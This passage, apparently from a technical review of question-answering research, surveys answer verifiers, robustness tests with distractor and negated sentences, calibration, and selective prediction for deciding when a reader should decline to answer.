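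Read + Verify did much better than Clark and Gardner's reader on numbers but worse on names and missing information. Its verifier may struggle with missing information because it receives only one sentence, though the two systems also use different readers. BERT and its later variant ALBERT did better than both in every row, so a stronger pre-trained network helped more than a second model built to check answers.

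### Adding a verifier to a stronger reader

*U-Net* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2018) combines a span predictor, a no-answer predictor and a verifier in one model, with all three trained together. It scored 71.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 74.2 for Read + Verify on the test set.

Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, kept two models but used strong pre-trained networks for both. Their system, Retro-Reader, is based on the idea that people skim a text before reading it closely. A "sketchy" module classifies the question as answerable or not. In parallel, a separate "intensive" module extracts a span and has an answerability head, a small output layer trained with its own loss.

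The final no-answer score is

v = 0.5 × (null score − best span score) + 0.5 × (unanswerable score − answerable score),

where the first bracket comes from the intensive module and the second from the sketchy one. The system should decline when v is above a threshold. The paper prints this rule the wrong way round, so code that follows it literally would answer the questions it ought to decline. In the paper's own example, the no-answer score is 1.73, the score for having an answer is 0.03 and the threshold is −0.98, and the system correctly declines.

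The F1 scores below are from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The range in the second row covers three versions of the head's loss.

| System | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader with a tuned threshold | 81.7 | 90.2 |
| With an answerability head | 81.7 to 82.0 | 90.2 to 90.4 |
| With a separate answerability model | 82.1 | 90.6 |
| Retro-Reader | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Two ordinary readers combined | not reported | 90.6 |

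The head added at most 0.3 points. Retro-Reader added 0.7 points to ALBERT, but it has twice as many parameters, and combining two ordinary readers added 0.4 points. Retro-Reader's design therefore accounts for about 0.3 points of its gain. Zhang, Yang and Zhao report that Retro-Reader's improvement is statistically significant, but they compared it with a single reader, not with two combined readers.

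With BERT, even the separate model involves a trade-off. The full system's score on unanswerable questions rose from 83.0 to 85.2, but its F1 on answerable questions fell from 80.3 to 79.6. With ALBERT, both scores rose.

Retro-Reader's sketchy module doesn't receive the candidate answer, so it can't detect when the reader has chosen the wrong span from a passage that does contain the answer. It provides a second estimate of whether the question is answerable. In one example, a passage ranks Southern California third in population behind two other urban regions, and the question asks for the second and third largest *after* Southern California. ALBERT named the two larger regions, while Retro-Reader gave no answer.

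### Checking each condition in the question

A wrong answer often meets most of a question's conditions but fails one. *NeurQuRI* (Back, Chinthakindi and colleagues, 2020) introduces a module that extracts a list of conditions from the question and checks each against the candidate answer. If the question asks for the projected sea level increases in the fourth assessment report, an answer about decreases or about the third report fails a condition.

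NeurQuRI learns these checks with a loss based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words. It needs no hand-written list of conditions, though a learned weight doesn't always correspond to a condition a person would recognize. Back and colleagues report that adding the module to various readers consistently improved results on SQuAD 2.0. Zhang, Yang and Zhao list test F1 scores of 56.7 for BERT and 59.5 for NeurQuRI on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles.

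Zhou and colleagues made the conditions explicit in their 2019 work on overstability. Their method, *posterior regularization*, adjusts the reader's probabilities after it has scored the spans. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y, the adjusted probability is

q(y) = p(y) × exp(C Σ λ_k f_k(y)) / Z.

Each f_k(y) is a constraint score, which is positive when the sentence containing y agrees with the question and negative when it conflicts with it. The weights λ_k control how much each constraint counts, C sets their overall strength, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. There are three constraints:

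- The *entity* constraint compares names, dates and places.
- The *lexical* constraint compares other words, looking for synonyms and antonyms.
- The *predicate* constraint uses a small neural network to compare the verbs.

For the first two, a program pairs related words from the question and the sentence and looks them up in WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of word relations. A matching pair counts +1 and a conflicting pair −1, and an attention network weights each pair.

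In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question asks about large American cities in the 1780s. One sentence calls New York the largest since the 1790s, and another says Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. Suppose a reader gives New York 0.80 and Philadelphia 0.20, and only the entity constraint applies, with λ and C equal to 1. In the New York sentence, "America" matches and the decade conflicts. If the decade has a weight of 0.8 and the country 0.2, the constraint score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the Philadelphia sentence, both the country and the decade match, so the score is 1.

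| Answer | Original probability | Multiplied by | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.80 | exp(−0.6) = 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Philadelphia | 0.20 | exp(1) = 2.72 | 0.55 |

The correction changes the answer here, but it would not if the reader were more confident. If the reader had initially given New York a probability of 0.98, the same constraint would lower it only to 0.91.

Zhou and colleagues trained the reader and the constraints together, and the reader also learned slightly from the adjusted probabilities. They compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. The table gives F1 for BERT.

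| Training | Original examples | Meaning changed | Reworded, same meaning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 82.7 | 48.8 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Posterior regularization | 82.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Most of the improvement on examples with a changed meaning comes from the altered training data, since the constraints add only 1.6 points there. The constraints add about 4 points on each of the other two kinds of example.

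The constraints were most useful against changes missing from the training data. When the only altered examples in BERT's training data were changes of meaning, adversarial training gave an F1 of only 26.4 on reworded questions. Posterior regularization raised this to 66.1, still below the 73.1 from ordinary training. When the only altered examples were rewordings, F1 on examples with changed meanings was 48.8 with adversarial training and 77.2 with the constraints.

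These results don't show that the method detects unanswerable questions. Zhou and colleagues left such questions out of the test because most of the models had learned to choose the "unanswerable" option. They also report no calibration results, so it's unclear whether the adjusted probabilities are more trustworthy.

The predicate constraint contributed little. On an older reader, removing it lowered F1 on changed meanings from 72.4 to 71.8, and using it without the other two constraints gave 66.3, worse than adversarial training alone (69.0). The word-processing steps also caused errors. Of the 100 errors that Zhou and colleagues inspected, 59 arose because the software missed important words or failed to group them, as with "15 June 1520", and 12 because it misidentified how two words were related. On specialist documents, the method will probably need a good list of the field's names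 and synonyms.

### Verifiers for language models

Builders have a new reason to use separate verifiers with general-purpose language models, because they often can't retrain the model that produces the answer. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents ALIGN, a 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa that can serve as a verifier for any reader. ALIGN estimates whether one text supports all the information in another. It was trained on 28 datasets covering tasks such as fact checking and paraphrase detection.

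ALIGN verifies an answer by comparing the passage with the joined question and candidate answer. Some of its training examples address the gap in Read + Verify's data. To create these examples, Zha and colleagues deleted the correct answer from a passage, had a question-answering model produce a wrong one, and labelled the result unsupported.

Zha and colleagues added ALIGN to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's FLAN-T5. On SQuAD 2.0, F1 rose from 64.0 to 77.6 for GPT-3.5 and from 79.0 to 86.6 for FLAN-T5. These gains are somewhat inflated because they chose the threshold on the same questions they tested on, and ALIGN's training data included SQuAD 2.0. But with the same threshold, GPT-3.5 also improved from 72.0 to 80.9 on ACE-whQA, which was not in ALIGN's training data.

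On a simplified version of Natural Questions, the same threshold from SQuAD 2.0 lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 68.6 to 57.4. A new threshold chosen on the simplified Natural Questions raised F1 to 71.8. The verifier's scores were therefore useful there, but a verifier, like a no-answer score, needs a separate threshold for each kind of document.

Checks that reuse the language model's own computation need less compute. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes an answerability check for IBM's Granite model, which has 8 billion parameters. The check is a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour for one task. According to *Activated LoRA* (2025), the adapter has rank 32, so it adjusts each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, 32 numbers wide. For a matrix with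 4,096 rows and columns, that adds about 260,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million.

The adapter runs before the model writes an answer. If it classifies the question as unanswerable, the system can search for better passages instead of writing an answer it would have to discard. But a check at this stage can't detect mistakes in the answer, so the library has a separate adapter that estimates how likely each sentence of a finished answer is to be unsupported.

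An even smaller check is a *readout*, a linear classifier applied to a vector the model has already computed. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses vectors from near the middle of the network and sets the threshold on validation data. The check adds roughly one dot product of computation per question.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, tested what training data such a readout needs. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their real passages and another on the same questions with the passages deleted. They then calibrated both on the same labelled examples. The table gives the chance that a readout ranks a random answerable SQuAD 2.0 question above a random unanswerable one. The last column shows how many more F1 points a system scored with the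 first version as its veto than with the second.

| Model | Ranking, trained on real passages | Ranking, passages deleted | F1 advantage of real passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94.7% | 92.3% | 3.99 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.4% | 1.93 |

Realistic passages helped, and adjusting the threshold can't close the gap in ranking. But as with Read + Verify, F1 rose because the system kept more right answers, and it also kept more answers to unanswerable questions. It's also uncertain whether the readout was worth adding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues could not establish that, for Qwen, the better readout beat using no veto. For Gemma, they could not establish that it beat a simpler veto based on how likely the model was to write its standard refusal.

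In one of the more resource-intensive approaches, *A$^2$Search* (2025) has four language models vote on whether the retrieved evidence supports an answer. The candidate answers were possible alternatives for ambiguous questions, so most were unsupported. People then judged samples of the answers that passed the vote.

| Votes required | Share of candidates that passed | Passing answers that people accepted |
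|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 96% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 99% |

Requiring three votes instead of one removes roughly 96% of the bad answers that had passed, but also about half of the good ones. That may be acceptable for building a training set, where the builder can throw away good examples, but less so for a system that has to answer users. The four models labelled between 8.5% and 20.8% of candidates as supported, so the results from a single verifier would depend heavily on which model was chosen.

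### When a second model is worth its cost

The designs differ in whether they check the candidate answer itself and in how much computation they add.

| Design | Uses the candidate answer? | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-answer loss or answerability head | No | Almost nothing in use |
| Readout from a language model | No | About one dot product |
| Answerability adapter | No | A short extra output from the same model |
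| NeurQuRI | Yes | A module on top of the reader |
| Posterior regularization | Yes | Word processing and database lookups |
| Retro-Reader | Only in the module that extracts it | A second full network |
| Read + Verify, ALIGN | Yes | A second network for each answer checked |
| Four-model vote | Yes | Four language-model calls |

A head inside the reader is usually enough if the builder can train the reader on realistic unanswerable questions and the main problem is passages without answers. The first improvement to try is a stronger pre-trained network. A separate no-answer loss is also worth trying because it takes little effort, but it may improve a strong reader by only a few tenths of a point.

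A second model makes more sense when the builder can't retrain the reader, or when the reader often picks the wrong span from a passage that does contain the answer. In the second case, the verifier should receive the candidate answer and be trained on the reader's mistakes. It should also receive more than one sentence if the evidence is spread across the passage.

Before adopting a verifier, it is worth testing it as a veto on the answers that the reader would show. Suppose a reader answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong. If the verifier blocks 45 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones, the error rate among the answers shown falls from 15% to 8.5%. That is an improvement if showing a wrong answer does more than 0.56 (25/45) times as much harm as withholding a right one.

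You can then raise the reader's own threshold until it also withholds 70 answers, and count how many of those are wrong. If the number is close to 45, the verifier isn't adding much. If you can run a second network, it also makes sense to compare the verifier with a second ordinary reader, because adding one accounted for more than half of Retro-Reader's gain. A verifier used as a veto needs to run only on the 600 answers the reader would give, whereas averaging requires a verifier score for all 1,000 questions.

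## Checking what training on unanswerable questions has changed

Most of the no-answer scores, auxiliary losses and verifiers described so far use the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 for training. A reader that does well on these questions may have learned to check whether the passage supports its answer, or it may have learned new shortcuts that work only on similar questions. Because the SQuAD 2.0 score can be the same either way, researchers have tested such readers with distractor sentences, other datasets and real users' questions.

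### Distractor sentences and forced answers

A reader that checks for support should be harder to mislead with a distractor sentence, because the sentence doesn't support its fake answer. Tran, Do and colleagues tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), using BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant pre-trained to fill in whole missing spans. They trained each network once on SQuAD 1.1 and once on SQuAD 2.0, then added a distractor to the end of each passage with a program much like AddOneSent, but without crowdworkers to correct its sentences. One question asks for the body of water to the east (the Colorado River), and its distractor reads "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west."

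The table gives F1 on answerable questions. In the last column, Tran and colleagues ignored the no-answer option and took the reader's best span.

| Reader | Passages | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, free to decline | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 88.4 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| BERT | Distractor added | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | Original | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
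| RoBERTa | Distractor added | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | Original | 91.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SpanBERT | Distractor added | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

When they can decline to answer, the SQuAD 2.0 readers look no more robust than the others. The distractor lowers their F1 by 23 to 27 points, compared with 21 to 25 for the SQuAD 1.1 readers. But they fail differently. The distractor changed RoBERTa's answer from right to wrong on 24.5% of questions after training on SQuAD 1.1, and on only 8.0% after training on SQuAD 2.0. On another 20.5%, the SQuAD 2.0 reader switched from the right answer to "unanswerable". Both failures get an F1 at or near zero, but a user would rather see no answer than a confident wrong one.

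A reader trained on unanswerable questions may give fewer wrong answers only because it abstains more often. Forcing it to answer every question shows whether it has also become better at choosing spans. Under this test, the two versions of each reader score within 0.2 points of each other on the original passages. With a distractor, the SQuAD 2.0 version leads by 4.6 points for RoBERTa, 5.8 for BERT and 7.2 for SpanBERT. So training on unanswerable questions taught the readers to rank the real answer above the fake one more often.

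However, on the 1,212 questions where RoBERTa switched to "unanswerable", its second choice had an F1 of only 44.7, so declining to answer also prevented many wrong answers. Forced answering can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it, since it only makes sense if someone already knows that the question has an answer.

The advantage carried over to most other datasets. Across five of them, the forced SQuAD 2.0 readers averaged 42.3 F1 with distractors, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 readers. Without distractors, the forced SQuAD 2.0 readers scored 0.8 points lower than the SQuAD 1.1 readers. With distractors, they did worse only on HotpotQA, where SpanBERT's score fell sharply while BERT's and RoBERTa's improved.

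### The negation attack

Tran and colleagues suspected that the readers judge whether a question is answerable using only the sentence that shares the most words with it. This works for many SQuAD 2.0 questions. If someone has made a question unanswerable by changing one name or adjective, a reader can notice the mismatch with that sentence and decline to answer without reading the rest of the passage.

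To test the idea, Tran and colleagues built distractor sentences that obviously conflict with the question. A program inserts "not" before the question's first adjective, generates a fake answer and turns the two into a statement. For example, when the question is which choice is typically left independent and the passage's answer is "encoding", the added sentence is "base64 choice is typically left not independent". This doesn't change the real answer, so the reader should still return "encoding".

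The F1 scores of the three SQuAD 2.0 readers fell by 57 to 61 points, from about 78–87 to 21–29. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the readers switched from the right answer to "unanswerable", as the one-sentence explanation predicts. On another 18% to 23%, they switched to a wrong span. Those errors suggest a different fault, because a reader that picks the fake answer has ignored the "not".

The experiment doesn't fully establish the cause of the drop. Tran and colleagues didn't try the negation attack on the SQuAD 1.1 readers, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from training on unanswerable questions. Many of the sentences were also clumsy. Of 100 they checked, 43 were fluent and meaningful, 49 were meaningful but not fluent, and 8 made no sense.

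### A new loss and a second answer

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tried to remove two possible causes. One is BERT's usual treatment of an unanswerable question as having an answer at the first marker. Their reader has no such option and declines when its best span score, s(i) + e(j), is negative. The training loss has to give that zero point a meaning:

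L = 2 × L_QA + L_tag.

L_tag applies a sigmoid to each start and end score s separately. The loss is −log σ(s) for the correct start and −log(1 − σ(s)) for every other position, and likewise for ends. In an unanswerable passage, the second term applies to every position. L_QA is the ordinary softmax loss, except that for an unanswerable question the target assigns each of the n positions an equal probability of 1/n.

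The two parts could pull in opposite directions, so Tran and Kretchmar checked that positive scores always come down. For an unanswerable question, the loss changes with the start score s(k) at a rate of

σ(s(k)) + 2 × (p(k) − 1/n),

where p(k) is the softmax probability of position k. If s(k) is zero or more, the sigmoid is at least 0.5. Their inputs have 384 positions, so the second term can't fall below −2/384, or about −0.005. The rate is therefore above 0.49, and training lowers the score. With the span scores used earlier, such a reader would answer from the passage scoring 6, 2 and 1 and decline on the one scoring −1, −5 and −6.

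The other possible cause is that SQuAD questions never have more than one answer in the passage, so a reader may learn to treat a second candidate as a sign that something is wrong. Tran and Kretchmar gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second answer. They paired each question with ten other passages, ran ten readers on them and took the most frequent prediction that differed from the real answer. They used a language model to turn that prediction into a statement, then inserted it at a random point in the original passage. Both answers counted as correct in training. For a question about a 1948 resolution on genocide, the added answer was "Resolution 46/3", which is false but supported by the altered passage.

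The table shows average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, all trained on SQuAD 2.0. AGent is a set of unanswerable questions, each an existing question paired with a passage found while searching for an answer.

| Test | Ordinary training | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
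| AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Answerable, distractor added | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Answerable, negated sentence added | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |

The full method cuts the average damage done by the two attacks from 40.7 points to 13.2. The second answers account for the improvement, because the new loss alone leaves the damage at 41.3. They also help on SQuAD 1.1, where readers can't decline. Without the sigmoid part of the loss, they raise F1 with a distractor from 66.7 to 73.8. So relying on there being a single answer hurts the ordinary readers' choice of span as well as their decision to decline.

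The results without attacks are harder to interpret. On SQuAD 2.0, the full method loses 4.9 points on answerable questions and gains 5.0 on unanswerable ones, and the ordinary reader might do much the same with a stricter threshold for answering. Some of the gain on AGent may also come from declining to answer more often, since AGent has no answerable questions that would show the resulting losses. Declining more often can't explain the gains under attack, because those questions are all answerable and declining scores zero.

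### Confidence after training on altered text

These results don't show how confident the readers were in the mistakes they still made. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, examined this confidence with a different kind of training data. They replaced a quarter of the characters in SQuAD passages with Unicode characters that look identical to a person but make the words unfamiliar to the model, leaving the text containing the answer unchanged. They trained BERT on clean passages, on a set with half the passages altered, on fully altered passages, or on clean and altered copies together.

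On altered passages, the readers trained on none or half gave wrong answers with confidences anywhere from 0 to 1. The two trained on more altered text gave wrong answers with confidences above 0.8. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as 1 minus the average entropy of the start and end probabilities, with entropy scaled from 0 to 1. In a 150-word passage, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to start and end probabilities of about 0.88.

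Training on altered text also reduced the number of errors, so these readers may have been better overall but with remaining errors that were harder to detect. The comparison covers only wrong answers. If confidence in right answers rose just as much, a higher threshold could still separate right answers from wrong ones. A later version of the study, *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021), warns that conclusions about a model's behaviour depend on the dataset. A builder who adds altered or unanswerable examples should therefore measure the effect on confidence directly.

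### Other datasets and real users' questions

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, wrote much simpler questions than SQuAD's to test whether readers could still recognize when an answer was missing. The questions in their dataset, ACE-whQA, are about where and when events happened, and each text is about a sentence long. For example, "John was born in New York" doesn't tell us where John married or when he was born. The text contains a place name that a reader could wrongly give as the answer to the first question, but no date that it could give for the second.

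A large BERT reader was trained either on SQuAD 2.0 alone or first on MNLI and then on SQuAD 2.0. MNLI is a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | ACE-whQA, answerable | ACE-whQA, competing candidate | ACE-whQA, no candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.4 | 62.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
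| MNLI with all three labels first | 79.2 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MNLI with "contradiction" or "not" first | 81.1 | 78.1 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The reader trained only on SQuAD 2.0 answered more than 70% of the questions for which the text had no place or date of the right kind. This is surprising because even crude type matching should help here. It probably happened because SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers had to make sure every unanswerable question had a plausible answer in the paragraph, so the reader could learn to reject a bad candidate without learning what to do when there is no candidate.

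The three-label version did far better on unanswerable questions and no worse on answerable ones, so it wasn't just declining to answer more often across the board. Its training included sentences that a text neither supports nor contradicts, which is similar to asking a question that the text doesn't answer. The two-label version scored higher on SQuAD 2.0, so someone choosing a reader by that score would have picked the one that was much worse at recognizing unanswerable ACE-whQA questions.

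The exact figures depend on the training setup. Tran and Kretchmar's ordinary BERT reader scored 52.3 on questions with no candidate, while Sulem and colleagues' larger reader scored 28.5. Averaged over three networks, Tran and Kretchmar's new method raised the no-candidate score from 60.8 to 78.3 and the competing-candidate score from 40.2 to 54.4, while the answerable score stayed at about 66. The improvement looks real but was uneven across the networks. RoBERTa gained on all three kinds of question, BERT got slightly worse with competing candidates, and SpanBERT made very large gains but lost 4.5 points on answerable questions.

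Training on one kind of unanswerable question can harm performance on another. As Tran and Kretchmar trained an ordinary RoBERTa reader on SQuAD 2.0, it got better at SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but worse at AGent's. Readers trained on AGent also transferred poorly, averaging 78.8 on AGent's unanswerable questions but 27.4 on SQuAD 2.0's.

Real users' questions differ from both. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, and TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers of 11 languages. The table shows how often each method correctly classified a question as answerable or unanswerable.

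| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Classifier that sees only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Full reader | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |

Reading the text adds 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only about 10 on the other two. Each dataset had a different reader, trained on its own kind of question, so the table shows how hard each dataset is, not whether training on one helps on another. Natural Questions also gives the reader a whole document with each question, averaging 131 paragraphs. Pairs of annotators agreed on its labels only 78.9% of the time.

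Asai and Choi examined 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions to find out why they were unanswerable. In 38%, the question was vague or malformed, such as a song title with no question. Another 25% were ordinary factual questions paired with a document that lacked the answer, 20% needed a long explanation, and 6% needed evidence from several places. In 8%, annotators had missed an answer. Only 3% had a false premise, the closest match to the altered details in SQuAD 2.0.

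The reader wrongly classified only 7.2% of the malformed questions as answerable, but 24.1% of the factual questions paired with the wrong document. For example, when asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a document about a different song, "My Life", it answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. Even training on real users' questions, about half of them unanswerable, hadn't stopped the reader from matching words.

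### Whether calibration can repair the training data

Some of the drop in performance on new datasets comes from a badly placed threshold. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* compares two classifiers that use a language model's internal vectors. One is a logistic regression. The other subtracts the average vector for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction, then scores a new question by how far its vector points that way. On unseen datasets, the share of unanswerable questions recognized fell by an average of 30.2% for the logistic regression and 7.4% for the direction. Resetting the direction's threshold on each new dataset brought its overall score to within 2.6% of the score for a direction computed from that dataset.

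Recalibration did not fully make up for poor training examples in the October 2026 comparison described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained language-model readouts on unanswerable questions with and without their passages. After calibrating both versions, they measured *Brier loss*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for answerable and 0 for unanswerable. On SQuAD 2.0, Qwen's loss was 0.106 with the passages deleted and 0.088 with them kept. Gemma's was 0.121 and 0.099. Most of the improvement came from separating answerable from unanswerable questions better, which recalibration cannot do.

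Realistic passages were better in only some settings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with the difference between average vectors and added the model's own output score, deleting the passages gave a slightly lower loss for Gemma on SQuAD 2.0. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, deleting them gave a lower loss in three of four such comparisons. Which training examples work best depends on the method that learns from them, so they need to be tested with that method.

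High accuracy on RepLiQA can also be misleading. A classifier given only the number of words in the question and passage reached 95.3% accuracy, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, while the readouts trained on real passages reached 91.6% and 86.8%. On SQuAD 2.0, simple text classifiers reached only 51% to 54%, so high accuracy there is better evidence that a method relates the question to the passage.

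### Telling a better reader from a more cautious one

A fair comparison holds caution constant. Suppose a new reader declines more unanswerable questions than the old one but also more answerable ones. The figures here are invented:

| Reader | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 10% | 70% |
| New reader | 18% | 80% |
| Old reader, stricter threshold | 18% | 81% |

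The new reader's advantage disappears once the old one is equally cautious. If the old reader had reached only 74% in the last row, the new one would have a real advantage of six points at this level of caution. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds is worthwhile because one reader may be better only when it declines many questions.

The next test is to force both readers to answer the answerable questions, with and without distractors. Any gain that remains is an improvement in choosing spans. The readers are then allowed to decline again, and each kind of change in their answers is counted separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average score. When Tran and colleagues added distractors to unanswerable questions, BERT's score fell by only 2.9 points, but the model started answering 10.4% of the questions and stopped answering another 7.4%.

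Adding a negated sentence to some answerable passages and an unrelated sentence of similar length to others can show why a reader declines. If only the negated sentence makes it decline, the reader is probably relying on the sentence closest to the question. If both do, any inserted text may be enough to make it decline. The unanswerable questions should include some with a plausible answer in the passage and some without, since Sulem and colleagues' reader failed on both kinds.

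Before relying on a new test set, it helps to train one classifier on the questions alone and another on word counts. If either performs nearly as well as the reader, the set can't show that the reader checks whether the passage supports its answer. Passages with the text deleted are also a poor test. Zhang and colleagues found that their readouts separated these from real passages almost perfectly, but this was little evidence of how well the readouts handled harder cases.

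A good score on another dataset doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked SQuAD readers by their reliance on five known shortcuts and by their scores on several datasets. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement with the shortcut ranking was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions and only 0.09 for Natural Questions.

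Štefánik and colleagues measured the shortcuts directly by splitting SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, then comparing accuracy on the two groups. To test for the one-sentence shortcut in the same way, an evaluator could split the answerable questions by whether the passage has a second sentence that closely resembles the question, then check whether the reader declines more often when there is one.

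A final check is to compare confident errors before and after training as a share of all questions, using the same probability threshold for both readers. Looking only at the errors, as Wu and colleagues did, can make a reader seem worse when it has only eliminated its less confident mistakes. Mislabelled questions can also distort the count. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, 26 of 100 misclassified questions had the wrong label.

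## Using the reader's confidence to decide when to abstain

A system can give fewer wrong answers, to both answerable and unanswerable questions, by withholding answers that are probably wrong. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. The reader returns an answer and a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is MaxProb, the probability of the reader's top span.

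### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. The table shows both for five hypothetical answers.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage with the threshold set here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | No | 100% | 40% |

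The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Risk usually rises with coverage, but it can also fall. In this example, it drops from 33% to 25% when the threshold is low enough to include the right answer at 0.70. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. For someone with a fixed limit on errors, the highest coverage that keeps accuracy at, say, 80% is more useful.

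Halving all five confidences would change their calibration a lot but would not change the curve, which depends only on the order of the confidences.

Calibration errors harm the ranking of answers by confidence when they differ between groups of questions. If a reader is too cautious on one group and too confident on another, wrong answers from the second group can outrank right answers from the first.

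### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues found this problem in a BERT reader trained on SQuAD 1.1. They tested it on five sets of 8,000 answerable questions. Half of each set came from SQuAD and half from one other dataset: NewsQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions or SearchQA, which pairs trivia questions with snippets from web searches. The reader's EM was about 81 on SQuAD, between 40 and 49 on four of the other datasets, and only 18 on SearchQA.

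At a MaxProb of 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar datasets. Suppose it gives 100 answers of each kind at this score:

| Questions | Answers at 0.6 | Right | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 80 | 20 points too low |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 45 | 15 points too high |
| Both | 200 | 125 (62.5%) | 2.5 points too low |

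Anyone who measured calibration only on the mixture would conclude that the reader was almost perfectly calibrated at this score. But accuracy matches the score only because of this particular mix of questions. If 90% of the answers at 0.6 were to unfamiliar questions, only 48.5% of all answers at that score would be right.

The reader's confidence is low on SQuAD because each question has one reference answer in training but several in testing, so the reader gets credit for spans that would have counted as wrong in training. When Kamath and colleagues allowed only one reference answer, the reader was well calibrated on SQuAD and still overconfident on the other datasets.

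A threshold chosen on the mixture has the same fault. At the threshold that gave 80% accuracy overall, about 92% of the answers shown for SQuAD questions were correct, compared with 58% for the other dataset. A user who asked only unfamiliar questions would get wrong answers about 42% of the time, even though the system appeared to meet a 20% error limit.

### Training a calibrator to predict errors

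Kamath and colleagues train a calibrator to estimate the chance that the answer is right, and use that estimate instead of MaxProb as the confidence score. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes seven inputs: the passage length, the answer length, and the five highest span probabilities.

They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the reader hadn't trained on and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets, and used 800 more to tune it. That other dataset never appeared in the test, because a builder can't know in advance everything that users will ask. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing one dataset for the calibrator and a different one for the test.

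| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with 2,000 unfamiliar questions added to the reader's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained only on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

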